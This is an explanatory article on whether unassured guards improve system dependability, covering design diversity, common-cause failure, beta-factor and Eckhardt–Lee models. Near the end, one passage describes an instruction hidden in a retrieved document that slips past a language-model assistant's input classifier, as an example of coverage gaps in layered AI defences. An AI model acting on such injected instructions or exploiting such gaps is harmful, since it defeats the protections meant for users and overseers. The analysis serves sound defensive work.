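# Does an unassured guard make a system more dependable? Defence in depth, design diversity and independent failure

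## What is an unassured guard, and what is claimed for it?

In safety engineering, a guard is a second system that checks a primary system, or the situation the primary has to handle, and can put the system into a safe state when the primary fails. The guard is unassured if nobody has a justified argument that its failures stay below a stated bound. Some argue that even an unassured guard makes a system more dependable, because separate teams can build the guard and the primary, the two will then fail on different occasions, and the probability that both fail together is the product of two small probabilities. This argument has attracted more interest because many recent systems contain machine-learned parts, which cannot be assured in the usual way.

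### Demands, faults and failures

A simple example is a reactor that must shut down when its coolant gets too hot. The primary system, A in formulas, reads temperature sensors and drops the control rods if the readings exceed a limit. The guard, B, reads the pressure and drops the rods if it passes a limit of its own. Either can shut the reactor down alone, so engineers call the pair a one-out-of-two system, or 1oo2. Overheating goes unchecked only if both fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a real 1oo2 system at Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, while its secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

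A demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly to prevent harm. The usual measure of a protection system is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a demand drawn at random from those it meets in operation. The software-based system at Sizewell B was required to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands. The pfd depends on the mix of demands as well as on the system. A system that handles slow overheating well and sudden overheating badly will have a low pfd in a plant where sudden overheating is rare and a high one where it is common, even with the same code. The pfd does not count false alarms, in which a system shuts down a healthy reactor, and a second system with the power to trip the reactor can add to those.

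*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard terms for what goes wrong in a system. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose a programmer forgot that a broken temperature sensor reads zero. That oversight is a fault, and it lies dormant as long as the sensors work. When a sensor breaks, the software records a coolant temperature of zero, which is an error. If the coolant then overheats and the rods stay up, the system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification exactly but the specification was inadequate. This matters for guards because two teams can work faithfully from the same wrong specification.

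In the technical report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. Assurance is the work of justifying that belief, which makes it different from reliability. An unassured guard may be excellent or useless, because "unassured" means only that nobody has that justification.

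Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original definition is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. A guard that catches half of the primary's misses brings a system closer to meeting the second definition as soon as engineers install it, even if nobody knows that it does. It adds nothing under the first definition until somebody can justify relying on it.

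### Two senses of "independent"

Redundancy means having more than one system for the same function. If the reactor had two identical copies of its primary system, the second would help if a relay in the first wore out, but not with the forgotten sensor reading, because both copies would contain that fault. Diversity is meant to guard against such shared faults. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as the presence of two or more independent, redundant systems with different attributes, chosen to make common-cause failure less likely. Common-cause failure is the failure of several systems from one shared cause. The systems can differ in working principle, manufacturer or design team, and one of the agency's examples is a trip on both a pressure limit and a temperature limit. Defence in depth is a wider idea, consisting of successive levels of protection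 that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm.

Both definitions contain the word "independent", and the IAEA calls the independent effectiveness of the levels "a necessary element of defence in depth". This is a sensible requirement for designers, but it is not evidence that a given pair of levels meets it. The word is also confusing here because it has two quite different uses.

Two systems are developed independently when people build them with separate teams, methods or data, and no communication. An auditor can check this by looking at who worked on what. Independent failure is instead a property of how the systems behave, and it holds when the failure of one on a demand does not change the chance that the other fails on it. Suppose the pressure guard fails on one in a thousand of all overheatings. To fail independently of the primary, it must also fail on one in a thousand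 of the overheatings that the primary has missed. If it fails on one in five of those, the two do not fail independently, even if they were developed independently.

Littlewood and Rushby report that earlier experiments and probability models had already shown that the second sense cannot safely be inferred from the first. Some demands are intrinsically harder than others, so a failure of one system makes it more likely that the demand is a hard one and that the other system will fail too. An assessor therefore cannot claim a pfd of 10⁻⁶ for a pair of channels just because each has a pfd of 10⁻³. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat this point as well known in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Still, Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe an informal practice in which an assessor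 picks a cautious pfd for each channel and then multiplies the two, as if the caution made up for the doubt about independence.

### The argument for the unassured guard

The usual way to use a component that nobody can assure is to put an assured guard around it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is controlled by machine learning and counts as safe as long as it stays inside a specified portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the boundary, a conventional guidance system can take over when the aircraft crosses it, and engineers know how to assure both. The safety case for the whole system then depends on the guard, and the assessor needs to assume almost nothing about the machine learning.

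Engineers cannot assure the machine-learned part directly by testing it when the required failure rate is very low. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and one knows nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours without failing are about even. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, roughly the rate required for catastrophic failures in airliners, a single system would have to be on test for around 115,000 years. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing by examining the design until they have good reason to think that it contains few faults or none. They cannot do this for a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does well on its examples, but no one understands its operation in enough detail to say why it must do well on similar cases. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*,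 Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude that engineers have to treat such components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. This view is at one end of a spectrum of opinion. Others hold that careful training, analysis and testing can give a network some assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby grant that this approach has merit when well executed.

The difficulty is that the guard may need machine learning as well. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and conventional software can form only a crude picture of a street. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly separate assuredly guarded systems from unassuredly guarded ones, whose guards themselves depend on AI, typically for perception. (An ordinary relay box with no safety argument behind it would be just as unassured in the sense used here.) An assured guard on a car may brake too hard or too often for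 anyone to put up with it, whereas a guard with better perception may behave acceptably but lacks assurance. At this point they turn to diversity as a last approach that might offer some hope. The argument that they consider goes like this:

1. Any guard, even an unassured one, provides redundancy.
2. Engineers can develop and implement it in complete independence from the primary system, with a different design.
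3. Its failures might therefore be independent of the primary's failures.
4. The pair could then be better than the primary by multiplication, so that two systems with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or less would give 10⁻⁸ overall.

The argument is attractive because, if it worked, two systems of ordinary quality would do the job of one extraordinary system with a fraction of the effort. By the rule of thumb about testing, showing a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about ten thousand test demands without a failure, which is laborious but conceivable, while showing a pfd of 10⁻⁸ takes about a hundred million.

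Bloomfield and Rushby do not endorse this argument. They offer the figure of 10⁻⁸ with the warning that it ignores issues of independence, and they call the multiplication "simplistic". Their objection is to step 3, not to steps 1 and 2. They see no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, because of a variant of the obstacle that defeats assurance by testing, and no strong reason to believe that they do. Some circumstances are hard to interpret, and all the components may go wrong in them together. Bloomfield and Rushby do accept that one can establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. They also have little doubt that architectures with diverse components are generally more reliable than those with a single component, but they consider it hard to show that diversity helps in a particular case and to estimate by how much.

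Step 4 has another gap, which would remain even if the two systems did fail independently. Multiplying their pfds requires a figure for each system, but an unassured guard is by definition one for which nobody can justify a bound on the pfd. Anyone who claims a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or less for the guard either is guessing or has grounds for the claim, in which case the guard is assured to that extent. Given independence but no figure for the guard, we can say only that the pair's pfd is the primary's pfd multiplied by some unknown fraction.

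*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a more modest use for the same guard. A machine-learned safety system sits between a car's primary driving system and a simple, assured emergency brake. Suppose the primary system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. At close range, the emergency system would detect an unclassified obstruction and brake hard, but the safety system could have detected the object earlier and made the car change lanes. Nobody can assure the safety system, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it reasonable to suppose that it will fail "somewhat independently" of the primary system. That is enough here because the safety claim rests on the assured brake, and the safety system only has to make hard braking rarer. Nuclear plants use a similar series of protection systems.

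The version of the argument that multiplies probabilities is nonetheless used well beyond reactors and cars. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form, in which, if the layers fail independently, an attack succeeds with a probability equal to the product of their miss probabilities. It also includes the complaint that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the two extremes for techniques meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 have a joint failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent. If they fail in exactly the same conditions, the joint probability is still 0.1, ten times worse than a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. The assumption about dependence therefore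 changes the result by nine orders of magnitude, even though each technique is just as reliable on its own.

### Three claims

People who defend an unassured guard may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the guard helps at all, meaning that the system misses fewer demands with it than the primary would alone, and that the guard causes less harm than it prevents. The second is that the guard helps by a stated factor, for example that this guard on this reactor cuts missed demands at least tenfold. The third is that the probability of both the primary and the guard missing a demand is the product of their separate probabilities of missing one.

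Suppose the reactor's primary system and its guard each have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and the reactor overheats a hundred million times. The primary misses ten thousand of these overheatings. If the two systems fail independently, the guard misses one of those ten thousand, and the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁸. But suppose the guard misses two thousand of them, because they involve a rare condition that confused both design teams. This is consistent with the guard's own pfd, since it still misses ten thousand overheatings in all. The pair then has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is five times lower than the primary's pfd alone, but two thousand times higher than the figure obtained by multiplying the two pfds. In the worst case, the guard misses the same ten thousand overheatings as the primary and contributes nothing.

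We know the factor of five in this example only because the example stipulates it. An assessor of a real pair of systems knows at most their separate failure rates, not how often both fail together. According to Littlewood and Rushby, there is ample evidence that design diversity can work in some average sense, but very little evidence of how much it helps even on average, and estimating the reliability of a particular diverse system remains very difficult. A regulator who has to license one reactor needs a numerical claim. Given a pfd for each system, multiplying the two would easily supply the number, which partly explains why assessors keep returning to this method.

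## How do the failure probabilities of a primary and a guard combine?

The reactor example already contains the general rule. The primary missed ten thousand of a hundred million overheatings and the guard missed two thousand of those, so the pair's pfd was 10,000/100,000,000 × 2,000/10,000. The guard's performance on all the other demands has no effect on this figure, because there the rods drop whatever the guard does. In general:

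P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last factor is the conditional miss probability, the chance that the guard fails on a demand on which the primary has failed. The rule holds for any two systems, however closely related. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, gives the rule in both orders, since one can equally well start with the probability that the guard fails and multiply it by the probability that the primary fails given that the guard has failed.

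### Independence and the possible range

If the two systems fail independently, P(B fails | A fails) equals P(B fails), so the probability that both fail is the product of their pfds. Multiplying the pfds is correct only in this case.

Rausand calls the dependence between two items positive when the failure of one makes failure of the other more likely, and negative when it makes it less likely. The probability that both fail is higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities under positive dependence, and lower under negative dependence. His example of negative dependence is a pair of machines that shake or heat each other. When one is down for repair, the other is shaken or heated less, so it is less likely to fail. He considers positive dependence more relevant in most risk analyses. It can also be expected between a primary and a guard, because some demands are hard for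 both.

The two pfds alone do not fix the chance of a joint failure, but they do limit it. The pair cannot fail more often than either of its members, so the chance is at most the smaller pfd. At the other extreme, the two systems may never fail on the same demand. This is possible unless their pfds add up to more than 1, in which case there are not enough demands to keep the failures apart. Together:

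max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B fail) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Here P(A) and P(B) are the two pfds. If both are 10⁻⁴, the pair's pfd can be anywhere from zero to 10⁻⁴. The product, 10⁻⁸, is very near the bottom of that range.

A guard's pfd is enough by itself to establish an improvement only if it is lower than the primary's. If the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the guard's is 10⁻⁶, the pair's pfd cannot exceed 10⁻⁶, however dependent their failures are. But if the guard's pfd is 10⁻⁴ or higher, the upper limit is the primary's own 10⁻⁴, so the guard's pfd alone does not establish any improvement. Nobody can justify a pfd for an unassured guard, so the only safe upper limit for the pair is again the primary's pfd.

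### What a guard can and cannot change

That limit is still enough to establish part of the weakest claim made for guards, that they help at all. In a pure one-out-of-two system, neither member can block the other, so an unchanged primary still handles every demand it handled before the guard was added. Adding the guard therefore cannot raise the chance of a missed demand, and it lowers that chance if the guard catches any of the primary's failures, that is, if the conditional miss probability is below 1. This argument doesn't require the failures to be independent or the guard's failure probability to be known. It does require the primary to stay as good as it was, which may not happen if people take less care over it because a guard exists, and it ignores false alarms.

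The size of the improvement depends only on the conditional miss probability. If the guard misses one in twenty of the primary's failures, the pair misses one-twentieth as many demands as the primary alone. The guard's pfd over all demands can be a very poor indicator of this probability. A well-made guard might have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ but miss half of the demands that the primary misses. A crude guard might fail on one overheating in five, but mostly on slow ones that the primary handles easily, and so miss only one in a hundred of the demands that the primary misses. With a primary at 10⁻⁴, the well-made guard gives a pair with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The crude guard gives a pair with a pfd of 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times better, even though its own pfd is two thousand times worse than the well-made guard's.

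This makes a guard hard to test. Ten thousand test demands drawn at random from operation will contain, on average, one on which such a primary fails. The other 9,999 provide evidence about the guard's pfd, but hardly any about the probability that the guard fails when the primary does.

### One pair under five assumptions

We can judge the effect of dependence most easily by keeping both pfds at 10⁻⁴ and changing only the assumption about how the failures coincide.

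If the primary and the guard fail independently, the guard misses one in ten thousand of the primary's failures, the same fraction that it misses of all demands. The pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

**A correlation of 0.01.** To define a correlation between failures, give each system a variable that equals 1 on a demand where it fails and 0 on a demand where it works. The covariance of the two variables is P(A and B fail) − P(A)P(B), which is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds the product. A variable of this kind has variance P(1 − P). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so rearranging gives:

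P(A and B fail) = P(A)P(B) + ρ √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

When both pfds equal p, this simplifies to p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is almost exactly 10⁻⁶, so the total is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. The pair is therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than if the failures were independent, even though most fields would treat a correlation of 0.01 as zero. The difference is this large because the first term shrinks with p² and the second only with p.

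Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs. With equal pfds, a correlation of 0.01 means that the guard misses about one in a hundred of the primary's failures. If the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the guard's is 10⁻², the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1. At that value the guard misses all of the primary's failures, so the guard is useless even though the correlation looks weak.

Suppose a shared cause accounts for 5% of each system's failures, both systems fail whenever it is present, and their remaining failures are independent. The probability that both fail from the shared cause is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each system fails for other reasons with probability 0.95 × 10⁻⁴, so the probability that both do so together is the square of that, about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 5.01 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Making the guard's other failures ten times less likely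 would barely change the total.

**Incomplete coverage.** A guard's coverage is the share of hazards it can detect at all. Assume the guard can detect 90% of the hazards behind the primary's failures but misses 1% of those. It misses all of the other 10%, perhaps because it has no sensor for them. The conditional miss probability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the pair's pfd is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵.

In this case the 90% refers to the hazards that the primary misses, because a guard that could not detect a tenth of all overheatings would have a pfd of 0.109, not 10⁻⁴. Yet if the primary failed equally often on the hazards that the guard could and could not detect, the pair's pfd would still be 1.09 × 10⁻⁵. A guard about a thousand times worse over all demands would therefore lower the pair's pfd by the same amount. Better detection within the covered hazards would help little. If the guard never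 missed a hazard that it could detect, the pair's pfd would fall only to 10⁻⁵, whereas widening the coverage to 99% would lower it to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

If **the guard misses half of the primary's failures**, for whatever reason, the conditional miss probability is 0.5 and the pair's pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Assumption | Conditional miss probability | Demands both miss, out of the primary's 10,000 | Pfd of the pair | Improvement on the primary alone |
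|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0001 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 0.0101 | 101 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 99 times |
| Shared cause behind 5% of failures | 0.0501 | 501 | 5.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 times |
| 90% coverage, 1% missed within it | 0.109 | 1,090 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 times |
| Guard misses half | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 times |

An assessor who knows only that each system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ cannot tell which row applies. All five guards help, and an engineer would probably be glad to install most of them. But anyone who claims a pfd of 10⁻⁸ for the pair is relying on the first row, and a correlation too small to notice in most data would put the pair in the second.

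### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have long had to put numbers on shared causes, and the model that they use most often for this is the beta-factor model. Rausand presents it in terms of failure rates. Let λ be the rate at which an item fails. Split it into a part λ_I for failures that affect only this item and a part λ_C for failures from a cause that it shares with the others:

λ = λ_I + λ_C and β = λ_C / λ

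Beta (β) is the fraction of an item's failures that are common-cause failures, so it is also the probability that a given failure of that item had a shared cause. In this model a shared cause disables every item, so β is very nearly the conditional miss probability of the second item in a pair. The 5% example above applies the same model to pfds, with β = 0.05.

According to Rausand, analysts estimate beta from expert judgement, checklists or data on past failures. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions. These cover topics such as the physical separation of the channels, diversity of technology and design, the maturity of the equipment, maintenance procedures, staff training, and control of temperature and humidity. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta between 0.5% and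 5% for the logic that makes the decision, or between 1% and 10% for the sensors and for the final elements that carry it out.

If two items each have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the pair has a pfd of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a beta of 0.5% and about 10⁻⁵ with a beta of 10%. No set of answers gives a beta of zero, and even with the best possible score, the pair's pfd is about fifty times the product of the two individual pfds.

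These percentages are useful conventions, but there is less evidence for them than their precision might lead a reader to assume. The British nuclear industry's standard approach, the unified partial method, calculates beta as a weighted sum of scores on eight factors, including separation, safety culture and how well people understand the system. Rausand notes that statistically significant estimates of the weights are hard to obtain because common-cause failures are so rare, and that the relationship between the factors and beta is not obviously linear.

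Because beta is the shared fraction of all failures, lowering it without also lowering λ leaves the calculated total unchanged. Suppose a set of detectors has a hundred failures, ten of them from shared causes, and engineers eliminate five of the ten by moving the detectors apart. The true total falls to 95. An analyst who lowers beta from 10% to 5% but leaves λ alone still calculates a hundred failures, with five shared failures now counted as individual ones. Rausand points out that analysts could correct for this but often forget to. The C-factor model, a variant, defines shared failures as a fraction of the individual ones, so the total falls as it should.

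The beta-factor model suits hardware because it treats channels as alike. Rausand explains that many common-cause models start from complete symmetry, in which every channel has the same constant failure rate and any combination of a given number of failed channels is as likely as any other. That is reasonable for three pumps of the same make. Analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, apply such models to groups of components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Plants run many such components and can collect records of how they fail.

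A software fault causes a failure on every demand that activates it, so two identical copies of a program that receive the same inputs will share all failures from that fault, and beta for those failures is 1. If the programs differ, beta could be anything below 1, and there is no population of similar pairs from which to estimate it. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the model to software in digital control systems. They stress that analysts must first identify the software attributes that would make redundant components fail at the same time.

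A primary and its guard are also unlikely to have the same pfd. Suppose the primary's pfd is 10⁻⁴, the guard's is 10⁻², and a shared cause makes both fail with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶. That cause accounts for 5% of the primary's failures but only 0.05% of the guard's, so the pair has no single beta. An analyst who took 5% of the guard's pfd by mistake would get 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the pair, which is impossible because the pair can't fail more often than the primary alone.

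NRC staff have warned that uncertainties in how they model common-cause failure could also lead them to overestimate it in some cases. For an unassured guard of a new design, though, a beta taken from a checklist would still be a judgement about broadly similar systems, and nobody would have observed how often this guard fails when its primary does.

### More than two layers

The rule for two systems extends to any number. For three layers:

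P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail)

Each further layer adds a factor, which is its probability of failing on the demands that got past all the layers before it. Zio (2025) describes accident sequences this way, with each system's chance of failure depending on whether the system before it succeeded or failed. This dependence can arise when components in different systems draw power from the same electrical bus.

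Checking the layers two at a time is not enough to justify multiplying all the pfds. Suppose three layers each have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and every pair fails together with probability exactly 10⁻⁸, as independence requires. These double failures could still all occur on the same demands. All three layers would then fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, which is ten thousand times the 10⁻¹² that multiplication would give.

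A shared component has a more drastic effect. Let c be the probability that a component on which every layer depends has failed when a demand arrives, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the layers fail for separate, independent reasons. Then:

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × …

Adding layers makes the product on the right smaller but does not change c. In the example with a shared cause behind 5% of failures, c is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adding a third layer like the other two, and subject to the same cause, lowers the system's pfd from 5.009 × 10⁻⁶ to about 5.000001 × 10⁻⁶, a reduction of less than 0.2%. If the layers failed independently, the third layer would reduce the pfd by a factor of ten thousand.

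With less reliable layers, the first few additions do help. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques, each with a failure probability of 0.1. If a shared cause accounts for 5% of each technique's failures, two techniques fail together with probability 0.014, three with 0.0059, four with 0.0051 and all ten with 0.0050, so the last six barely reduce the probability. The probability for all ten lies between the extremes that Dung and Mai calculated, 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.1, but is much nearer to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale.

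Shared components like this can be simple. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors that can fail separately but are connected to the process through one common tap. Neither sensor can detect high pressure if solids plug the tap or if somebody miscalibrates both sensors. Analysts can model each shared cause they can name as an event with its own probability, and keep beta for the causes they cannot list.

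Sensor processing can have the same effect in systems that are otherwise diverse. Littlewood and Rushby cite the October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in angle-of-attack data. That software had no diverse backup. They also want as little coordinating mechanism as possible between the two channels of a protection system, because with much additional machinery, one cannot derive the system's reliability from that of its channels.

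Extra items can sometimes bring the failure probability below the floor given by the formula. In the beta-factor model a shared cause always disables every item at the same time, but a real cause can disable some and spare others. Rausand describes a room full of gas detectors where the humidity has risen. All the detectors become more likely to fail, but they will normally fail at different times, perhaps far apart. An extra detector could then still be working when gas escapes, and regular testing might find the first failures before the rest occur.

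Gaps in coverage can put a floor under the combined failure probability even where the layers share no component. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a language-model assistant at an insurance company, using illustrative rates and treating the layers as independent. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model refuses it 60% of the time, a classifier on the input stops 70% and a filter on the output stops 50%. The attack gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. If the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant looks up, the input classifier never inspects it, and adding that classifier to the model lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%. If the assistant retrieves a file that the user has no right to see, all three layers stop nothing, whereas an access check on each document cuts the success rate from 100% to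 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to the reactor. Suppose a shared cause makes its two systems fail together on 5 × 10⁻⁶ of demands, and engineers can add a third system. One with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would add almost no protection if the same cause disabled it. A crude device that failed on one demand in ten would reduce the combined pfd to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, provided that it did not depend on the shared component and failed independently of the other two.

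## Why do separately built systems fail on the same demands?

Some demands are harder than others, so two teams can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recount in *Modelling software design diversity* that early builders of redundant software seem to have assumed that keeping the teams apart would be enough to make failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that even perfect separation does not guarantee this.

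### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee treat both the demand and the program as random. The demand comes from the mix that the system meets in operation, as in the definition of a pfd. The program comes from an imagined population of all the programs that a given development process could produce from a given specification, each with some probability of being the one that a team writes. Two teams that work separately make two independent draws from this population. Nobody could list all these programs, but the idea gives "independent development" an exact meaning.

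The difficulty function, θ(x), is the chance that a program drawn from the population fails on demand x. A demand can be difficult in this sense even if the code to handle it is trivial, as when most teams forget that a broken sensor reads zero.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented population of four programs and five possible demands:

| | Demand 1 (99% of demands) | Demand 2 (0.1%) | Demand 3 (0.4%) | Demand 4 (0.45%) | Demand 5 (0.05%) |
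|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (teams write it 10% of the time) | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| Program 2 (20%) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 3 (40%) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 4 (30%) | works | works | works | works | fails |
| **Difficulty, θ(x)** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Demand 3 has a difficulty of 0.6 because programs 2 and 3 fail on it, and a team writes one of those two 60% of the time. The average difficulty over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.0058, which is the mean pfd of a single program.

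Suppose two teams each write a program. On demand 3, each program fails with probability 0.6, and the two draws are independent, so both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Likewise, both fail on any given demand x with probability θ(x)². In operation, nobody knows which demand will come next, so we average θ(x)² over the demands. The result is 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 we would get by multiplying the two mean pfds.

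In general, with E[ ] for the average over demands and Var for the variance:

mean P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two mean pfds. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if θ(x) is the same for every demand that can occur. So unless all demands are equally hard, the probability that an average pair fails together is higher than the product of the mean pfds. The pair is still more reliable on average than a single program, because θ² is smaller than θ wherever θ lies between 0 and 1. In the table's population, the mean pfd falls from 0.0058 for a single program to 0.0037 for a pair.

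Dividing the formula by E[θ] gives the conditional miss probability for a randomly drawn pair:

P(B fails | A fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

The guard's pfd, averaged over all demands, is E[θ]. It is higher on demands where the primary has failed, because those demands are probably hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee compare separately built systems to two coins tossed under the same condition, which is one of two chosen with equal probability. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The probability is higher because the coins share a condition, even though neither affects the other.

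### A few hard demands are enough

Suppose that 1% of the demands on a reactor's protection system are hard, and that the primary and the guard each fail on 1% of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. If separate teams build the two, the pair's pfd is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the product of their pfds, 10⁻⁸. The pair does worse than that product because the primary fails only on hard demands, where the guard's chance of failing is one in a hundred, compared with one in ten thousand across all demands.

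A correlation of 0.01 between the failures produces almost exactly this much dependence. Two systems can therefore be this dependent even if they share no components or specification mistakes and their developers never communicate.

The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. Each row below describes two systems that both have a pfd of 10⁻⁴:

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that each system fails on a hard demand | Probability that both fail | Multiple of the product |
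|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |

Improving both systems does not necessarily make their failures more independent. Eckhardt and Lee stress that low difficulty does not imply independent failures, because the departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies across demands. If better development removed failures on moderately hard demands but not on the hardest ones, each system's pfd would fall but the conditional miss probability would rise.

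The argument also covers hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a model by Hughes in which operating environments, including maintenance policy, take the place of demands. Consider two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, the environment is probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too. If a tenth of environments stop every pump of that type and the rest stop none, both pumps fail 10% of the time and the second adds no protection. If each pump instead has a 10% chance of failing in every environment, both fail 1% of the time. Real pumps will lie somewhere between these two cases.

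### Systems from two different processes

A primary and its guard seldom come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this case in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They give each process its own population of programs, and hence its own difficulty function, θA for the primary and θB for the guard. On any fixed demand the two systems still fail independently, with joint probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over demands gives:

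mean P(A and B fail) = E[θA θB] = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pfdA and pfdB are the mean pfds of systems from the two processes. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the demands that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other. If the processes are identical, it equals the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair's mean pfd is lower than it would be if the failures were independent.

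Suppose that 1% of overheatings are sudden, another 1% happen during start-up, and neither system fails on the remaining 98%. Both systems have a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Sudden overheatings account for 99.9% of the primary's failures and start-up ones for 0.1%, while the guard's percentages are reversed. The primary then fails on a sudden overheating with probability 0.00999 and on a start-up one with probability 0.00001. Each type contributes 0.01 × 0.00999 × 0.00001 to the probability that both systems fail, so the pair's pfd is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. That is a fifth of the product of the two systems' pfds, 10⁻⁸, and the covariance is about −8 × 10⁻⁹.

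This happens only when the systems are extremely different. If each had 1% of its failures on the other's hard demands instead of 0.1%, the pair's pfd would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸, twice the product. The same 98% of demands would still be easy for both systems, which raises the covariance. Even so, this pair would fail about one-fiftieth as often as two systems that both had the primary's weaknesses.

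Deliberately using different methods for the two systems is called forced diversity. The case for it doesn't depend on a negative covariance. Since (θA − θB)² cannot be negative:

E[θA θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

The left side is the mean pfd of a pair with one system from each process. The right side is the average for two same-process pairs, one from process A and one from process B. If the same-process pairs are equally good, a mixed pair is at least as good as either, and strictly better unless the difficulty functions coincide. Littlewood and Miller prove a related result for larger one-out-of-n systems. All else being equal, engineers who build five systems using three processes should divide them 2:2:1 rather than 3:1:1.

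The qualification about equal quality matters in practice. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard for systems from process A, which fail on 1% of those, so that two A systems have a joint pfd of 10⁻⁶. Systems from process B fail on 2% of the same hard demands and on 5% of another tenth of all demands. The two processes look very diverse, because about 96% of B's failures fall on demands where A never fails. But an A system paired with a B system has a joint pfd of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice that of two A systems, because B is worse than A on the only demands where A can fail. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers about this trade-off between quality and diversity, and add that the statistical knowledge needed to resolve it is not usually available.

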